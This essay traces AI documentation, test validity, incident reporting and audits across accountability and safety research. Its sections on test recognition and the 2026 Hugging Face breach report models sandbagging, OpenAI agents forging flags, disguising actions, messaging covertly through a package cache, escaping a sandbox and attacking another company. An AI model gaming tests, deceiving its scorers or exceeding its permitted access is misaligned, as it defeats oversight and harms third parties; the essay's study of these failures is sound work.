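*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on the whole document rather than its safety tests. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from AI agents and checked the agents' findings by hand.

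The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They commonly published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

The fall is partly an effect of the method. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies that scored low. They list six companies that lost points between the two editions:

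| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. New indicators could easily explain the first three changes. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information, so some of the decline is real.

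IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the index's history, seven years after its researchers proposed FactSheets. That work may help explain the score, but IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies generally score well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, companies will only partly complete voluntary forms, however well researchers design them.

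### What the law requires

In Europe, developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Companies can meet them by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for two main documents. The first is a form covering the model's design, training process, data sources, energy use, intended tasks and acceptable uses, as well as what the developer did to detect bias in the data. The developer must keep this form for regulators and give relevant parts to businesses that build on the model, but does not have to publish it.

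The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, applies only to the most capable models. Before release, the developer must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its tests and safeguards, and include any reports from independent evaluators. The public may get a summary. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

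California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who releases a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish its release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way for the public to contact them. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why. The law allows developers to publish these disclosures in "a system card or model card".

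Some short statements in Anthropic's September card look like answers to California's list: Claude "outputs text only", it usually replies in the user's language, and people can reach the company through a support page. Anthropic lists the California law and the EU Code among the rules its compliance framework covers.

Both laws again require developers to state a model's intended uses, publicly in California and mostly in confidence in Europe. Neither requires results by group for a general-purpose model. The AI Act does require makers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to document accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used. European law has in effect split the contents of the 2019 model card between the company that trains a model and the company that applies it.

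### Choice or oversight?

This split is defensible. A developer can sort test photographs of faces by age and skin type, but usually doesn't know the age or race of a chatbot's users. The same model may also rank job applicants at one company and write software at another, and the company that builds the hiring tool knows which groups to compare. A list of intended uses is also less informative for a model that people can use for almost anything.

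The old fields are still useful despite these difficulties. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for broad intended uses and also asked developers to list uses they advise against, which a general-purpose model has as much as any other. Their comment filter also took text as input, and they tested it by swapping terms for different groups into the same sentences. A developer could do the same with job applications, or compare answers to questions written in different dialects. If only hiring companies run such tests, each must find the same fault separately, and some won't look.

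The developers almost certainly knew about the fields. OpenAI had reported accuracy by race for CLIP two years before GPT-4. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 (2024) had sections headed "Intended Uses" and "Unintended Uses", which the company later dropped. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) still has a section on intended usage, so a general-purpose model can have one. Replacing intended uses with prohibited ones therefore looks like a choice. Dropping group results was probably a choice at first too, though a less deliberate one, because developers added tests for new dangers and the older breakdown had no obvious place among them. In the introduction to its September card, Anthropic gives no reason for leaving the breakdown out. Newer authors who have only seen long safety reports may not know that anything is missing.

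System cards, STREAM and audit cards all began as credited adaptations. Obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, came later, as the name became ordinary vocabulary. For example, Brundage and colleagues don't cite the model card paper, and a California statute uses the term. The strongest candidate for reinvention is the idea of documenting a whole system instead of a single model, which Arnold and colleagues had published in 2018. But OpenAI credited system cards as a source, so it adapted a later version of the idea and missed the earlier one.

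## Test validity and incident reporting

A developer can follow every rule in a reporting standard and still mislead readers if its tests don't measure what their names suggest. Accountability researchers raised this problem for software used in hospitals, schools and courts, and safety researchers later raised it for tests of dangerous abilities. Both fields also had to decide how to respond when an AI system does harm outside a test, including who must report the harm and how to protect outsiders who find faults.

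### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. A construct is a quality, such as intelligence or need, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a well-known failure in American hospitals. Software meant to select the patients with the greatest health needs for extra care had been trained to predict how much each patient would cost. It predicted costs well enough, but cost was a poor substitute for need because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black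 share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach used this case in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), where they argued that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and how a system measures it. Fairness is itself a construct, and people disagree about what it means, so two formulas for fairness may conflict because they measure different things.

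Jacobs and Wallach took their remedy from the social sciences. They recommend that researchers first check reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements give similar results, and then look for several kinds of evidence of validity. The table applies these checks to a safety test they did not discuss, a set of questions meant to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

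| Kind of evidence | What it shows | Example for a weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The measure looks plausible | Biologists agree that the questions are relevant |
| Content validity | It covers the whole construct | The questions cover getting materials as well as laboratory work |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with other measures of the same thing | Models with high scores also help novices most in supervised trials |
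| Discriminant validity | It doesn't mainly measure something else | The score reflects more than general knowledge of biology |
| Predictive validity | It is related to outcomes outside the test | Scores forecast what people can do with the model's help |
| Hypothesis validity | It supports what researchers already have reason to believe | Removing biology from the training data lowers the score |
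| Consequential validity | Using the measure has acceptable effects | Developers don't simply train models to refuse the test's questions |

A test can do well on some kinds of validity and badly on others. Many published tests of weapons knowledge have good face validity because experts wrote the questions. Predictive validity is much harder to establish because researchers can't ethically let volunteers finish building a weapon.

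### General-purpose benchmarks

Also in 2021, Raji, Emily Bender and three co-authors applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests that AI researchers use to compare models. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds a door marked "everything else", which leads outside.

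Raji and Bender argued that AI researchers treated a few benchmarks as general measures of progress, using ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language understanding. But each is a finite collection assembled for practical reasons. The best-known version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, more than 100 of them dog breeds, and GLUE is entirely in English. A model that improves on ImageNet has become better at recognizing ImageNet's categories, but not necessarily better at vision in general.

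They accepted that a benchmark can work well for a narrow, clearly described task. But they argued that no fixed set of questions can have construct validity for "general" ability, because nobody has said what such ability includes. They recommended relying more on audits, adversarial tests and close study of a system's errors.

This was an early warning about a problem safety researchers would face with frontier models, which developers sell as general-purpose. Researchers have partly avoided it by testing for particular dangers. "Can the model help with a cyberattack?" is narrower than "How intelligent is it?", but it still covers tasks as different as writing a deceptive email and finding an unknown flaw in an operating system.

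### A science of evaluations

In January 2024, Apollo Research called for more rigorous tests in the post *We Need a Science of Evals*. It warned that governments and companies were starting to base decisions on evaluations whose methods were immature. One of the post's main questions concerned construct validity, meaning what exactly an evaluation measures and whether people agree that it is a good measure of the concept they care about.

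The post also discussed how fragile results could be. Melanie Sclar and co-authors had found that changing only a prompt's format, such as spacing and punctuation, could move one Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is a failure of reliability, which has to be fixed first because a score that depends on punctuation can't be a good measure of anything else.

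Apollo's post is a plausible case of reinvention, since it presents the science of evaluation as something the field has yet to build. But asking what an instrument measures is an old idea, widely taught in the experimental sciences, and both fields could have taken it from there. That explanation is at least as good as reinvention. By 2021, accountability researchers had added a worked-out method for asking the question about AI.

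That method soon reached general-purpose models through the people who had developed it. Wallach, Jacobs and co-authors (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divided measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme from political science:

- the background concept, which is the loose set of meanings people give to a word such as "reasoning";
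- the systematised concept, an explicit definition chosen for the purpose;
- the measurement instrument, such as a set of questions and a way of grading them;
- the measurements themselves.

They argued that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a test without writing down a definition in between. When two teams then disagree about whether a model can reason, readers can't tell whether the teams used different definitions or one of them wrote a bad test. Writing down the definition separately also lets people who know nothing about machine learning object to it.

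In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and co-authors checked how common the problem was by examining 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. Around half of the benchmarks tried to measure concepts with vague or contested definitions, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

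Many benchmarks also reused material that was easy to get, such as school examinations. In mathematics examinations that ban calculators, examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on such questions is weak evidence of how it handles awkward numbers. Bean and co-authors recommended that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, choose representative questions, study the model's errors and argue explicitly for the test's validity.

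By January 2026, the term "construct validity" had reached proposals for frontier audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to safeguard "construct and ecological validity"; ecological validity means that a result also holds under realistic conditions. They cite Raji and Bender's benchmark paper and later work by Jacobs and Wallach, so they credit the research they adapt. A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the 2025 position paper, another sign that researchers often credit earlier work when the papers share an author.

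### When the model recognises the test

Safety researchers' own contribution is to study models that react to being tested. People have long gamed measures, as when teachers prepare pupils for a particular exam. But the hospital software Obermeyer studied couldn't detect that it was being studied, so Jacobs and Wallach had no reason to ask whether a system was hiding what it could do.

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and co-authors (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Apparent recognition of a test can also change how a model behaves, as it often did in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2.

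A model may also underperform on purpose, which safety researchers call sandbagging. Apollo tested this in 2024 by giving models arithmetic questions and a document that indicated a high score would lead the developers to remove the models' arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 99% when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. A low score on a test of a dangerous ability could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

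Deliberately failing a test is a new problem in AI auditing but a familiar one in psychology. Clinicians who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss can give a long series of two-choice questions. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers. Safety researchers could have borrowed such methods directly from psychology, which accountability researchers had already shown to be a useful source.

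A case from July 2026 shows a more ambitious kind of cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what OpenAI's agents did during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw couldn't be exploited, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

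Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. They thought the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they researched ways to fake the transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never added that check, and the flags alone would have earned a pass.

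ExploitGym therefore risked poor construct validity, because a pass could mean either that an agent had exploited the flaw or that it had learned to forge flags. An auditor would normally read the transcripts to find out which, but in more than 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent had disguised at least one action as another. All the successfully disguised actions they found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents also attacked another company in their attempts to learn more about the scorer.

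### Incident databases

Incident reports record what has gone wrong, rather than what might, which a test can show. Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting because investigators and airlines have collected reports of accidents and near misses for decades.

Safety researchers were early to incident reporting. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies how advanced AI might escape human control, and a co-author published a timeline of AI failures in 2016. In November 2020 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and campaign groups, launched the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Sean McGregor, complained that AI systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings". By the time he described the database in a paper, it held more than 1,000 reports, mostly news articles about events such as wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. McGregor credited aviation with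 the idea, so it again came mainly from an older profession.

The database counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment as an incident if an AI system is implicated. Anybody can submit or read a report. Because of this openness, editors depend on what has already become public, so a failure inside a company usually stays out of the database unless someone leaks it.

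The 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues called for standardised reporting of harms as part of auditing. Accountability researchers wanted reports mainly from the people a system had affected. Safety researchers later put more weight on reports by developers, who may be the only people who know that a model has escaped its test environment. McGregor, who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, has worked on both approaches.

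### Bounties for bias

The idea of paying outsiders to find faults comes from computer security. Many software companies run bug bounties, which reward hackers who report a vulnerability privately instead of using or selling it. Bias bounties similarly reward people who report discrimination and other social harms.

Twitter ran the first large bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Users had complained that its photo-cropping software favoured white faces. Twitter released the code and invited people to look for further harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces and altered them bit by bit until the software rated them as more important. The changes tended to make the faces slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other winners found that the software disadvantaged people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic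 script.

The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group, studied whether more organizations should offer bounties for finding algorithmic harms. Its report, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and others, describes bounties as promising but identifies several dangers. A company that runs a bounty decides which harms count and can use confidentiality terms to keep findings quiet. Hackers compete for prizes with no guarantee of payment, and people harmed by a system may not have the skills to enter. Addressing a harm may also require withdrawing the product, unlike a security flaw, which usually has a technical repair.

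Bounties are an exception to the usual order, in which accountability researchers propose something and safety researchers follow. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, recommended "bias and safety bounties" in April 2020, more than a year before Twitter's contest. It also recommended sharing information about incidents and developing third-party audits. Many of the co-authors worked on the risks of advanced AI, but some came from outside that field. JB Rubinovitz, an engineer, had suggested bias bounties on a blog in 2018. Neither community can claim to have invented them, and both were adapting a practice from computer security.

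### A safe harbour for outside testers

People who test a system without an invitation need legal protection more than prizes. In 2014 Sandvig warned that some audits might break websites' terms of use. Two years later, he and several other researchers sued the US government because they feared prosecution under an anti-hacking law for creating false accounts. In 2020 a federal judge concluded that merely breaking a website's terms was not a crime under that law. Companies could still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had asked Facebook for a safe harbour, which is a promise not to do either.

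Shayne Longpre and co-authors extended this to AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They pointed out that testers have to ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions to find out whether it will give them, but the leading companies' terms forbade such requests. Companies could suspend the accounts of testers who made them. Some companies also ran researcher access programmes, which let them choose their critics.

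Longpre and co-authors asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, was a promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing such work. For the technical safe harbour, companies could rely on an independent body, such as a university, to decide who qualified. Several hundred people signed an accompanying open letter, including Raji and Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.

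A year later Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about what testers should do after finding a flaw. It proposed standard reporting forms, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. It proposed the centre because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so telling a single developer leaves the rest exposed.

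People from both communities wrote the 2025 proposal. Rumman Chowdhury had run Twitter's bias bounty, and Markus Anderljung works on frontier safety at the Centre for the Governance of AI. McGregor also co-wrote it, as did specialists in computer security and law. The proposal is the clearest example so far of one continuous literature, because people who had worked on each earlier version helped write it.

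Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but stricter, "targeted" ones that would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices. They want to make sure that someone is liable for any damage an auditor causes. That caution makes sense for tests of cyberattacks, but journalists and campaign groups may struggle to show that they follow practices written for professional auditors.

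### The breach of Hugging Face

None of these protections would have revealed the most serious AI incident of 2026 in time, because it involved a model that no outsider could test. In July, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show what the models could really do. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company used only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

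The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared a service for downloading software packages and discovered they could leave one another messages by creating folders in its cache. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. One agent gave other agents hundreds of assignments. Some agents joined experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the rest.

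About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Many had recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it consisted of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

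Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible at least a week after they began to misbehave, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the incident the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping in a way that harmed a third party.

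### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines such an incident in four ways.

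| Definition in SB 53 | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody reported an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | An autonomous cyberattack, but far too small |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control without a reported injury |
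| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The only problem with the second definition is its size threshold. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control as possible sources of catastrophe. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

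The fourth definition requires no injury, but it excludes deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". In the law's text, this exception applies only to the fourth definition and only to tests meant to provoke the deception, though KQED and Goyal and colleagues describe the law as excluding evaluations more generally. ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, and OpenAI did not set it up to see whether agents would falsify their records, so the exception may not apply.

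Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified records 16 days later. That evidence strengthens the case for a duty to report but doesn't settle it. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer, which may or may not count as their developer's monitoring, and the law gives no method for judging whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

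Legislators had deliberately narrowed the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. These amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in actual harm, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. San Francisco Public Press also reported, in *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, that lawmakers had weakened a duty to report hacking.

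Even if the law had covered the breach, the public might have learned little, because reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised and combined information. Anyone can read the reports in the AI Incident Database, but companies don't have to file them.

OpenAI published much more than it had to. On 26 August it released a 37-page account of the hack, and the outside researchers released a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). By October, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*,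 2026).

### The terms of the outside inquiry

Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the breach with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their work at OpenAI's offices was planned for two days but took six, because OpenAI twice invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

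Their seven questions were:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

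The first two of the seven questions are about the models' uses and instructions, and the other five are about what the agents did and why. None covers what managers knew or when they knew it. Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. Crash investigators would consider it essential to examine organisational failures, and Raji and Dobbe had argued for doing so, as had Brundage and colleagues.

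OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the agreement. Wijk and colleagues reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they noted. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and said this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

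Wijk and colleagues' own method raises a question of validity. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they had to let AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to state plainly that an agent had acted maliciously. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

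Still, the inquiry improved on OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, which was that the models suspected Hugging Face of storing the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

### Would a broader definition have covered it?

The AI Incident Database's definition covers the breach, since it includes harm to property and has no minimum number of victims. A reporting system like the one Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022 might have covered it too, although they had in mind people harmed by an algorithm, and the victim here was a technology company.

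Definitions of harm were only part of the problem. Hugging Face publicly reported the attack within days, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible. A system that relies on complaints from victims would have received a report without this most important fact, which only OpenAI could supply. The breach therefore required both accountability researchers' broad definition of harm and the safety community's idea that developers have a duty to report.

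Safety advocates had supported a broader reporting duty. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of certain incidents that increased the risk of severe harm, even if no one had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right, though the state could still have disputed whether the risk of severe harm had increased. SB 53 is narrow more because of bargaining in the legislature than because of ignorance of accountability research.

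Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that important problems can be overlooked when they fall between the two fields. The breach was nearly overlooked in this way because it was too small to count as a catastrophe and didn't involve the unfair decisions about individuals that accountability researchers usually study.

Near misses are harder to fit into either field's definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents had already used the package service to communicate in May, and they caused an outage of the service in early July. Neither event had injured anyone or reached another company. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but its editors could hardly have learned of these. A legal duty to report them might have brought in outside experts before the attack on Hugging Face. Such a law would also have to distinguish these warnings from the many harmless oddities developers see in testing, and neither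 SB 53 nor the database's one-line definition explains how.

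## What audits changed, and what each community missed

Ignoring earlier research does the most harm when it leads someone to repeat a known mistake. By 2024 accountability researchers had learned a lot about what happens after an audit. One audit that the companies hadn't asked for had led them to improve three commercial products within months. But the first law to require such audits had produced very few that anyone could find.

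### After *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product classified faces in photographs as male or female. In some commonly used test sets, only about 5% of the faces had darker skin, so an overall error rate could hide serious faults. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from photographs of members of parliament, 46% of them darker-skinned and 45% women. They sent the paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. Security researchers follow much the same procedure when they find a software flaw.

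Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
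| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three original companies released new versions within seven months, and IBM did so in 66 days. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, without loss of accuracy for other groups.

Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 figures, so nobody can say how much those two had improved, and the other three companies might have fixed their products without the audit. But Amazon's gap in 2018 was about as wide as IBM's and Megvii's had been before the audit, so the improvement had evidently not spread to the whole industry. The most likely explanation is that the three companies acted because they were named alongside competitors.

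The audit also had limits. Companies may have tuned their products to this test, since the published paper explained how to rebuild it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers of which its software was at least 99% confident. An American government laboratory later tested a different task, matching two photographs of one person, and found false matches 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. To get more varied training data, IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

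### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

New York made audits of hiring software compulsory in July 2023. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

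impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so it lets an employer publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool.

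For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and co-authors asked 155 Cornell students to look for the audits as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that applicants are supposed to get.

Wright and co-authors could not say how many of the other 373 had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, and only the employer knows which of these it does. Two companies could use identical software to fill identical jobs, and only one of them would have to publish an audit. Wright and co-authors use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered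 their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not require one for its tool.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining can be sensible for the client. Wright and co-authors put the city's maximum fines at $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad numbers might help a rejected applicant or a federal agency win a much larger case.

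Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose ten more women in the example above had applied without stating their sex, and the software had rejected them all. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 110, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.73.

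### Enforcement in New York

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence", had received no new resources for the work, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

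New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found in December 2025 that complaints were hard to file. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

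The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had taken the companies' names from research at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). All 32 had published something, so neither review covered the far larger number of employers that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about.

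None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. Wright and co-authors concluded that researchers cannot tell, because they see too few audits and don't know which ones are missing. The law did create a market for auditors and make some information public. It still achieved little compared with *Gender Shades*, which had no legal force, although an academic who picks three famous products has an easier task than a city trying to cover every large employer.

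### Which audits lead to action

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) tried to identify what successful audits have in common. They compared 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 with the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies.

Journalists' audits were the most effective. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a technology newsroom, led to changes in the law, a settlement over Facebook's housing advertisements and the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups were also effective, often by going to court. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. The effects of academic audits were usually unclear. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, only 14% of abstracts mentioned accountability,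 while about a third mentioned bias.

Birhane and colleagues concluded that an audit's effect depends more on the choice of target, the clarity of the demand and the auditor's relationship with the people affected than on its timing or whether the auditor works inside or outside the company. A journalist who starts from a reader's complaint already knows who has been hurt and who could fix the problem. HireVue's audit, by contrast, was so general that critics found nothing in it to base a specific demand on.

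These conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for them is fairly weak. Birhane and colleagues chose prominent organisations outside academia and looked for documented effects, which favours groups that publicise their successes. Academic audits can also take years to have an effect. Nobody knows what would have happened to the liver algorithm without the journalists.

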